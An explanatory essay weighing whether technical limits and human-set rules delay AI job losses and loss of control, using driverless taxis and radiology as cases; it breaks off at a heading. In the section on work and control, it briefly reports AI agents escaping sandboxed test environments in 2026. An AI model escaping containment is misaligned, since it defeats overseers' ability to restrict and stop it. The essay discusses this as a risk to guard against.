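# Do technical shortcomings and human-set limits protect jobs and human control from AI in the near term?

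## The reassurance and how it can be tested

Since the early 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly meant large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. Companies increasingly sell them as agents, which work on a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Their spread has raised worries that AI might take over people's jobs, and that people might lose control of AI systems, meaning the ability to direct, correct and stop them.

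A common reassurance is that advanced AI will not soon threaten employment or human control, because the systems still have unsolved technical problems and because people decide where they may be used. "Soon" can reasonably mean the near term, from now to about 2031.

That reassurance combines two claims, that AI cannot yet do what would be dangerous and that people will not let it. The first relies on technical barriers, which are gaps in ability or reliability that currently keep AI systems from a given use or harm. The second relies on human-set limits, which are restrictions people impose on AI. These can include laws, licences, contracts, company policies and access rules. They can also include sandboxes, which are isolated test environments meant to keep an AI under training or evaluation away from the internet and other computer systems.

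The claims can fail one at a time. Suppose a hospital bans a diagnostic program that does not work. The ban and the program's failure each protect patients, and either would be enough. Once the program works, only the ban protects them, and the hospital finds out for the first time whether its managers will keep the ban when the program would save them money. If nobody has yet had a reason to break a rule, the fact that people have followed it is weak evidence that they will continue to.

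### AI as a normal technology

The most developed version of the reassurance is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They reject the view of AI as a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. They call their forecast a median outcome but don't give probabilities.

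Their argument about speed distinguishes four stages that people often conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, including the reorganisation it requires. In an example from Jotwell, a review of legal scholarship, a developer trains the next language model (invention), someone builds a better legal research tool on it (innovation), and somebody has to persuade law firms to use the tool (diffusion). The last step involves habits, budgets, liability and training, which a better model does little to speed up.

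Each stage also needs its own kind of measurement. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure models, experiments on how much a tool helps its users measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the final stage, which he calls adaptation. On this view, a benchmark score is not a forecast of unemployment, because it measures the first stage and unemployment is an outcome of the fourth.

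Narayanan (2026) applied the same four stages to software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Models improve quickly. Coding agents turn their abilities into something programmers can use. Early adopters began by asking for programs in casual language and have since worked out more disciplined methods. In the last stage, adaptation, the industry rearranges itself around the tool, as factories once did around electric motors. Narayanan thinks this stage has not really started, even though software engineering took up AI early.

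The speed of the early stages is disputed. Narayanan's slides cite a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but add that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar figure to argue that adoption is fast. It reports that 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took about five to reach. Both can be right, because Anthropic's figure measures how many people use AI and Narayanan's slides also consider how much they use it. Hours of use matter more for jobs, though a survey of individuals may miss AI that firms have built directly into their own software.

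Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they hold that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They expect a growing part of everyone's job to be controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do and supervising it. Their reason, given in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), is that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys a system rather than when someone develops it, and the gap between the two gives companies, institutions and governments many places to step in. They add that this would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, since many of the limits on a system lie outside it. Medical licensing rules, for example, would still apply to a model that had redesigned itself.

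Ten months later, Narayanan told the Seoul conference that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, as one possible cause. He said he was not very worried about this, and he still held that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of a job. But the exception is a real concession, because in 2025 self-improvement was one of the cases the argument was supposed to cover.

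### The reply

Critics answer that these limits apply to today's systems and may not last. In an interview for Persuasion, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people still have to decide what software to build and take responsibility for the result. Mounk asked how much of that was "a function of the stage of the technology". Agents cannot yet judge which problems a company should solve, and he asked why that would still be true in three, five or ten years.

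The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) takes this argument furthest in *AI is not a normal technology*. Theahura complains that no one has given a reason why AI *cannot* do any particular thing that a human does, and says there is a known method for closing each gap, which is to pay enough people to record themselves doing the task and add the recordings to the next round of training. Theahura thinks the burden of proof has moved from those who say AI will manage a task to those who say it will not. The usual reassurance that new technology creates new jobs also fails if AI can do the new jobs. The one exception theahura allows is work that customers value because a human did it, which theahura considers a negligible part of the economy.

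The argument has three premises: there are some number of jobs, AI will end up doing any job that it does better than a human, and AI can do everything better. Theahura expects readers to dispute the third, but for the near term the second is weaker because it includes no date. Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that AI will one day do every task better and still say that it will take forty years to end up doing the jobs. The lack of proof that AI can never do a task also doesn't show when it will be able to. The argument does succeed against the lazier reassurance that AI will never be able to do something because it gets it wrong this year.

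Forecasts about the limits of chess computers have been both right and wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the Princeton essay, describes how the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. His forecast was a good reassurance for the decade it covered. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to nil. Kasparov won by only four to two, and lost the rematch the following year. Narayanan's slides argue that most tasks are unlike chess, where limits on how much people can compute hold them back. The reply cites protein structure prediction as a task where speed was not the obstacle and machines still far surpassed people.

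Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody can treat it as a normal technology (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He reasons that some further progress is certain because performance has grown fairly predictably with the computing power and data that companies put in, and they have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing facilities. He thinks an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner, although his list of dated predictions puts it in December 2028. Clark's company obviously benefits if people believe its product is momentous. He does not claim that every task is within AI's reach, and his conclusion depends on this trend in performance continuing.

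His account of Anthropic bears more directly on control. He reports that staff there increasingly check and manage AI's work instead of doing the work themselves, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predict for everyone. But he also says that one of the largest tasks is working out how to get out of the systems' way, since often "it is the humans that are slowing them down". If that pressure is common, which one founder's description of one company cannot establish, firms will have a continuing reason to reduce the supervision on which the normal-technology view relies.

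### Two dates

Much of this disagreement persists because the parties give no dates for their claims, or give dates for different events. Their claims are easier to test if we separate the date when a system becomes able to do something from the date by which people widely use it for that purpose. Technical barriers delay the first date, and human-set limits delay the second. A limit protects people if the delay is long enough for workers, firms or governments to prepare.

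Dating t1 takes some care. Capability means what a system can do at its best under test conditions, and a system may do well in a laboratory long before it is reliable enough for the use in question. The date can also change without a new model, because capability depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Economists often report an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. High exposure suggests that t1 has passed or is near for many of those tasks, but it can't be used to date t2.

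Some of the delay before t2 comes from limits that people set, such as union contracts, but most of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is unplanned, such as the three years a firm spends replacing its old databases. The difference matters because a legislature can quickly extend or repeal a rule but cannot vote to create or end slow reorganisation. Whatever the cause, a long interval between t1 and t2 builds up a capability overhang, the field's term for ability that already exists in models or hardware but that nobody has yet drawn out or put to use.

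The dates in this example are invented. In March 2028 an AI system becomes able to settle ordinary motor-insurance claims from photographs and repair bills. The law requires a licensed adjuster to sign every settlement, and insurers have old software to replace, so most of them do not use the system for most claims until March 2031. An adjuster who needs 18 months to retrain has enough time if she starts by September 2029. But the same 36-month delay is too short for a government that needs two years to pass and fund a retraining scheme and another 18 months to run it. The government would have to start by September 2027, six months before there is a capable system to show that the scheme is needed.

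Two changes to the story alter the result:

| Invented case | t1 | t2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature rule stays | March 2028 | March 2031 | 36 months |
| The legislature repeals the rule in late 2029 | March 2028 | March 2030 | 24 months |
| The technical barrier lasts two years longer, and insurers use the wait to replace their software and get the rule repealed | March 2030 | September 2030 | 6 months |

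In the second case, the adjuster who sensibly started in September 2029 has six months left instead of 18. Both the length of a limit and its reliability matter to her. The third case is a problem for the reassurance. Even though the technical barrier held for two extra years, t2 came earlier than in the first case, because the insurers prepared and the adjusters did not. Time before t1 helps only people who believe that t1 is coming, and a reassurance that AI cannot do the job discourages that belief.

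The two dates may also be linked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, sets out the argument that very capable systems could bring t2 forward by adapting to each organisation, solving their own deployment problems and learning on the job. But regulatory approval, liability, infrastructure and organised opposition could delay adoption however capable the systems become. The review calls the evidence mixed, and suggests that the question may stay open until systems far more capable than today's meet those obstacles.

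The test also applies to alarming forecasts. A forecast that some profession will vanish in five years usually combines an estimate of t1 with an unstated assumption that t2 will come soon after.

### Why work and control need separate answers

Large numbers of people would usually lose their jobs to AI only if large numbers of employers adopted it. Anything that slows adoption would therefore delay large job losses, and a rule that most firms obey still protects most of the workers it covers.

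People can misuse AI before organisations have adopted it widely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) answer the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which they say accepts the Princeton essay's view of the labour market but rejects its reassurance about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that the two arguments are different. Their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while the one about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and they note that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption. They also estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones at most, partly because of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. Restricting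 a model's release would therefore gain only months. They would use that time to build resilience by patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves.

Loss of control may not even need an attacker. It can start inside one laboratory, with a system that no customer has ever used, and in 2026 agents at AI companies did get out of test environments meant to contain them. Preparation for this kind of harm has to be in place by t1 to be useful, so t2 hardly matters. The limit also has to work every time, whereas a labour law can do its job even if it sometimes fails. However, a laboratory is a single organisation, and if its staff notice the trouble they can halt a system the same day. No government can act that quickly across an occupation spread over ten thousand employers.

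Narayanan's July 2026 exception therefore matters more for control than for jobs. Recursive self-improvement, if it happens, would start on a developer's own machines, before any of the slow stages of adoption. His argument that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end employment could still hold, but the argument that risks arise at deployment, where people have many chances to intervene, would be much harder to defend.

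## Driving: a task once thought beyond computers

The argument that technical limits protect jobs is older than language models. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which work would stay with people as computers improved, and they included driving in traffic. They thought that turning left across oncoming cars depends on so many things at once that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows, a passage Frey and Osborne quote in *The Future of Employment* (2013).

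The turn is hard for people too. *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, in Popular Science, describes a driver pulling out of a driveway who needs a gap in the traffic from one side and must also avoid cars in the lane she is joining. A programmer using rules would have to specify how big the gap should be and how that changes when the oncoming car speeds up, the road is wet or another driver waves her through. Experienced drivers make these judgments in a second or two and mostly can't explain how.

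The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. The economist David Autor applied this idea to jobs and called it Polanyi's paradox: work that depends on such tacit knowledge is hard to automate because programmers can't write instructions for a task if nobody can state its rules. Autor also thought engineers could get around this by simplifying the surroundings until an inflexible machine could operate in them, or by building machines that infer the unstated rules from large amounts of data.

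Progress on self-driving cars came mostly from the second way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through more layers that do the same. In training, engineers supply the right answer for each example, and an algorithm works backwards from the network's error to correct the weights. Around 2012, networks with many layers suddenly beat most other methods of interpreting images. A network trained on enough traffic scenes can pick out a cyclist without anyone having defined what a cyclist looks like.

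So Levy and Murnane were wrong to assume that a computer needed the rules, though they may well have been right that nobody would discover them. Karen Levy (2021), in a draft on automation and trucking, explains that it matters less than it once did whether a task is clearly definable and repeatable, so people whose work is not routine may be exposed to automation as well.

Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, uses driving to show that his profession underestimates machines. Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote in 2003 that computers could not readily take over driving, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. They were equally doubtful about medical diagnosis, though a later forecast about radiology overestimated machines. Frey and Osborne note that Google announced its self-driving Toyota Priuses in October 2010. But these were test vehicles that took no fares from taxi drivers,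 and the forecast about driving remained a good guide to drivers' incomes for almost twenty years.

### Promises with dates

Technology and car executives made the opposite mistake. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025. None came true on time, and by Brooks's reckoning none had come true by January 2026. Executives have continued to make such predictions. In October 2025 the chief executive of Tesla said that its supervised taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling a fleet of roughly 30.

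Brooks published his own dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) recalls that he published them because of the hype, which had people fearing, among other things, that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. People who feared this were more or less taking the executives' dates at face value.

His own forecasts did much better, though one is questionable. He said that 2032 was the earliest a driverless taxi would be able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within even a limited part of a major American city. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He does not mark the forecast as wrong, because remote staff help the cars out of trouble and the industry had promised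 cars that needed no such help. That is a fair complaint about the industry, but a human driver still loses the fare even if someone in a control centre occasionally advises the car.

Brooks had also expected cities to adapt their roads to driverless cars, which is Autor's first way around the paradox. He forecast special lanes for these cars and a ban on human drivers in part of a major city, and he thought the ban would be the turning point. San Francisco did neither, and Waymo's cars learned to drive there in ordinary traffic.

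The sceptics also declared victory too soon. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described them as vindicated because authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets for causing traffic jams, obstructing emergency crews and occasionally injuring bystanders. Brooks made his concession about Waymo a year later.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

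According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo launched commercial driverless taxis in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. Denver gets heavy snow, and eight months earlier Brooks had remarked that Waymo had made no promises about such cities. A September launch does not show that the cars can handle a Denver winter.

Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes, so national totals are estimates. The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* gives about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and 500,000 rides a week, while the title of Herger's post suggests a figure nearly twice as high. Either is far below the 300 million trips a week, including deliveries, that Uber reported worldwide.

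California's figures are more reliable, because companies have to report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the figures for July to September. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year before. Rides for the whole quarter were slightly down from the previous quarter, apparently in part because Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways for more than two months. Its cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove, which adds to the cost of running the service.

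The cars had 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the commission has published comparable data. This shows that Waymo is improving, but not whether its cars are safer than human drivers, because the commission counts any contact, however minor, and Hubbard has no matching figure for people. A fair comparison would use people driving on the same kinds of street in the same cities, and would define a collision the same way for both. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) states that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, but gives no numbers.

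People still do a good deal of the work. Waymo's remote staff helped cars that had stopped 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles. Brooks wrote that the companies do not advertise the rate but that observers believe it is once every few miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a car can request advice without stopping. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

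Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars all rely on the same staff for help, so many can get stuck at once. When the power went out across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark and the cars began sending staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

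Brooks also had an encounter outside his house that might support Levy and Murnane's view. A delivery truck was parked on the hill with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and an empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it three times to make it back off. He thinks any human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round. The car eventually did so, probably after a remote worker directed it.

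### Permits, suspensions and unions

California imposed the firmest human-set limit so far on Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that was the first to run a regular driverless service in the middle of a major American city. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human-driven car had hit her. The state no longer trusted the company and suspended its permits. Brooks notes that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors halted operations late that year and shut the service down in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits, took over the lead, and continued to run driverless cars in San Francisco.

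Companies still need permits for each expansion in California. In mid-August 2026 the state's commission approved Waymo's plan to extend its service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, and the number of counties Waymo reports on rose from five to 18. Tesla apparently could not get permits in 2025 even for supervised services in several cities where it wanted to launch.

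New York is the clearest case of organised labour stopping robotaxis. Governor Kathy Hochul dropped her proposal for pilot projects outside New York City under pressure from unions, drivers and transport workers, according to a Quartz report relayed by Money.bg's *Хиляди съкратени на Запад карат за Uber. Роботакситата започват да ги притискат*. In Atlanta, where robotaxis already operate, drivers and a union organiser have rallied for protection, CBS News' *Atlanta Uber drivers say Waymo robotaxis are cutting into earnings* reports. These are only two cases, but it is probably easier for a union to keep a service out than to remove one that already has passengers. New York's limit could also end quickly, because a later governor can revive the proposal.

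### Drivers' work and pay

Gridwise (2026), a company that collects data from gig drivers, used records from 2024 and 2025 to compare five cities that had driverless taxis with the country as a whole. Trips per hour for human drivers fell by 5.32% in the five cities and by 2.56% nationally, and in Los Angeles they fell by nearly 10%. Hourly pay before tips rose by about 2% nationally but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The national decline in trips was almost half as large as the drop in the five cities, so driverless taxis may explain only part of that drop, and the rest could have other local causes. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 2026) reported a newer Gridwise analysis, in which Los Angeles drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

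Waymo's market share is large enough to plausibly affect drivers' work. The research firm Yipit estimates that in June 2026 Waymo took 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, within the zones it serves. Știrile ProTV relays these figures from Business Insider in *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*, along with comments from Gad Allon, who studies gig work at the Wharton School. Allon calls 15% a serious shock that does not look like one, because drivers respond by working fewer hours or quietly leaving the platform. Anyone watching for layoffs would therefore miss it. Uber's chief executive has said the company is recruiting fewer drivers in some cities with driverless cars, though Uber also says more drivers are signing up on their own initiative.

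One Atlanta driver, Richard Feinburg, told CBS that he had lost perhaps 10% to 30% of his income, depending on the day. Uber and Waymo had suggested that self-driving cars would mostly take the short trips drivers did not want, but Feinburg says short trips are often the profitable ones. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that former Lyft drivers now clean and service the cars. This new work is unlikely to replace all the old work. The Daily Upside cites a George Washington University study projecting that a full transition would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%.

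### How long the limits held

Google's cars could drive themselves under test conditions in 2010. For carrying paying passengers around a large city in ordinary weather, a reasonable estimate of t1 is 2024. If t2 means that most rides are driverless, it has not arrived anywhere in the United States. The financial firm S&P Global expects driverless taxis to provide about 10% of American shared rides by 2030 and as many as human drivers by around 2041. That would put t2 about 17 years after t1, well beyond the near term, although San Francisco or Phoenix could reach it much sooner.

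Most of the delay up to 2024 was technical. The cars could drive long before they could do it dependably enough, and legal limits don't explain why executives with billions of dollars to spend missed eighteen deadlines. Technical and human-set limits are hard to separate completely, since California suspended Cruise because of what its cars did. Since 2024, the main obstacles have been cost, the supply of cars and the slow work of opening each city, while permits have mattered less. In New York, however, human-set limits account for nearly all of the delay.

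Drivers' pay may fall before t2, though. If the Gridwise figures do reflect competition from Waymo, drivers began losing income when robotaxis had about a seventh of the market, so the interval protects them less than its length suggests.

### Whether anyone can tell which tasks will stay hard

Forecasters still use a rule of thumb from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought evolution had refined the senses for a billion years and abstract thought for very little time. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) uses the idea to sketch which kinds of work will be hard to automate. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but could not outline the cats in a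 photograph as well as people do until the 2010s.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean sampling all tasks and plotting how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, because they are dull, and tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they make little progress on them. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, so the two kinds of difficulty seem opposed. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012. The main scientific ideas behind it already existed when Moravec published his book.

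This is a strong argument against using the paradox to make forecasts. Erdil makes the more modest claim that how hard a task is for humans is at best a weak guide to how hard it is for machines, and the history of driving fits that well enough. Narayanan offers some guesses, such as that AI does best in closed domains with fixed rules and quick feedback. A city street is not a closed domain, so his guesses need the same caution. He accepts this and says that a breakthrough in reasoning or robotics could come tomorrow. Brooks is confident that robot hands will remain pathetic compared with human hands until after 2036. His reasons are detailed and he may be right, but Levy and Murnane also had good reasons to doubt that computers could drive.

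Narayanan would rather prepare for technology that is clearly coming than guess at breakthroughs. Waymo's cars have been on public roads for more than 15 years, and he thinks policymakers should have spent that time working out how to compensate drivers. Many people noticed the cars only recently and now want bans. But a government that believed the executives in 2017 would have retrained drivers for a collapse that did not come. It could have avoided that by tying help to driverless cars' market share instead of a date. A fund that paid out once driverless cars took a tenth of a city's bookings would have paid nothing during the years of failed promises, and drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix would be eligible now.

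## Radiology: a forecast of replacement that failed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though according to The New Republic he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two other researchers on stage did not object.

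Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the advice was worse. A radiology residency in the United States often lasts five or six years, so a hospital that stopped taking trainees in 2016 would have begun to run short of new specialists in about 2021. The shortage would have begun at the earliest date Hinton gave for machines to outperform radiologists, and five years before his later date.

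According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim about image analysis holds up better, at least on test images. Deena Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a 2017 model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But better performance on one task was never a good reason to stop training radiologists.

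### Numbers, vacancies and pay

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collects recent American figures in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, says the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. A recruitment site counted 7,469 open jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Pay is probably better evidence of a shortage than the count of open jobs, since several postings can advertise the same job and recruitment sites benefit from talk of shortages.

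Some employers have added radiologists much faster than the profession has grown. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?*, a contributed article, says about 97% of diagnostic radiology places were filled. Fear of AI was not keeping many applicants away by then, although the doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of predictions that AI would replace radiologists.

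Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, up from 29% in 2024. But 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024. The College measures the shortfall against what patients need, so a shortfall does not mean that hospitals have the money to hire more radiologists.

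Meanwhile, AI products have multiplied. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices across all of medicine by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026). These are counts of products, and a hospital may use very few of them.

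### Narrow tools and unfamiliar hospitals

Most of these products do one task on one kind of scan, such as checking a chest scan for lung nodules. A radiologist would need dozens of them to get help with a whole day's work. Mousa reports that about 60% of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, and that scans for these conditions are only a minority of American scans.

Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Those hospitals may use slightly different equipment or record their data differently. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Developers don't always look for such problems. Among the 2024 models whose number of test sites was reported, 38% were tested on data from just one hospital. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for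 clinical benefits* reports that researchers looked for evidence on 1,357 cleared devices and found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

An earlier generation of software shows why such evidence matters. In 1998, after promising trials, the FDA approved programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, later paid radiologists $7 extra per screening to use them. The payment spread the software, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

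Today's tools are much better, but they have done little to reduce British radiologists' workload. The Royal College of Radiologists found AI in 75% of departments. More than half use it to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those say it has had no effect on their workload. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* adds that installing and checking the tools takes staff time that departments cannot spare. American payment rules don't apply in Britain, so these figures suggest that the tools' limitations, and the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would have protected most radiologists so far even without such rules.

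### Clearance, payment and liability

The FDA requires more of software that reads scans alone than of software that assists a doctor. Makers of assistive tools only have to show that their tools match products already on the market. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject scans it cannot handle, such as blurry ones. IDx-DR, which works without a doctor to check eye photographs for damage from diabetes, meets this standard by rejecting poor pictures and referring the patient to a specialist.

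IDx-DR is not a radiology product, and the FDA does not appear to have cleared any radiology software to read scans without a doctor. In June, the AI company Aidoc (2026) announced that the agency had given its software for drafting chest X-ray reports a special status meant to speed up access, but a clinician still has to approve the drafts.

Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) reimburse a radiology study only if a licensed doctor performs the final reading. Even if software were cleared to read scans alone, a hospital that used it that way would spend less on doctors but lose these payments.

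Malpractice liability is another barrier. Mousa quotes standard insurance wording that covers only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR promised to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they use it as labeled. Liability is therefore a weaker barrier for a company that trusts its product enough to cover its errors.

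Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, the country's largest such system, evidently thinks these rules make a difference. He said at a conference that "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed it, and Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports his view that AI now beats people at spotting breast cancer. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, replies that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. Both sides have a financial interest, since hospitals would save money on salaries and radiologists would lose work. Katz's claim is good evidence that a large employer would try replacing radiologists if the law allowed it, but weak evidence that the software is good enough.

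European regulators already allow software to read some medical images without a doctor. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays by itself, and claimed that it could automate up to 40% of daily reporting (FDAnews, *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application*, 2022). In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first such certification for breast screening (Constantin, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, 2026). Vara's software may report alone on examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads every other examination. The certification covers organised screening of the general population and excludes women who already have symptoms.

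Letting the software clear normal mammograms could remove a lot of work. In screening programmes across Europe, every mammogram is read twice, and Vara says about 97% turn out normal, so each examination the software clears could save two readings. But Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software, and the company says any rollout depends on national guidelines. Permission alone has evidently not changed practice much, since even four years after Oxipit's certification, Constantin describes almost every other product in the field as working alongside a radiologist.

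### How many more scans would keep radiologists employed

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. Autor told the New York Times that predictions of job losses often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do" (quoted in New Savanna, 2025). The study is old, though, and one reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans.

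Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year, equivalent to roughly halving the time per scan. The hospital laid off no radiologists. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals went digital.

Suppose a group of radiologists handles 5,000 scans a week in 1,000 hours, spending 360 on reading them and 640 on other work. AI then halves the reading time to 180 hours, so the same scans take 820 hours. If the other work grows in proportion to the scans, the group will need 1,000 hours again once it handles about 6,100 scans a week, an increase of 22%. In general, if reading takes a share *r* of the time and AI halves the reading time, the number of scans must grow by 1/(1 − *r*/2) − 1 to keep demand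 for radiologists constant.

| Share of time spent reading | Hours needed after reading time halves | Growth in scans that restores 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 820 | 22% |
| 80% | 600 | 67% |
| 100% | 500 | 100% |

The remote radiologists are clearly more exposed than the hospital staff in the 2012 study. The 22% also depends on the assumption that other work grows with the number of scans. Calls to surgeons probably grow that way, but teaching may not. If none of the other work grew, scans would have to double even in the first row, because extra reading would have to fill all 180 missing hours.

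The number of complex scans in Britain grew by an average of 5.9% a year over the past five years. At that rate, it rises by 22% in about three and a half years and doubles in about twelve. Britain also has a 32% shortfall of radiologists, which an 18% cut in work would not remove even if the number of scans stopped growing. Growth may not continue, however. The Royal College of Radiologists thinks hospitals carry out too many scans that do not help the patient, and wants the health service to control demand better.

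### Other occupations

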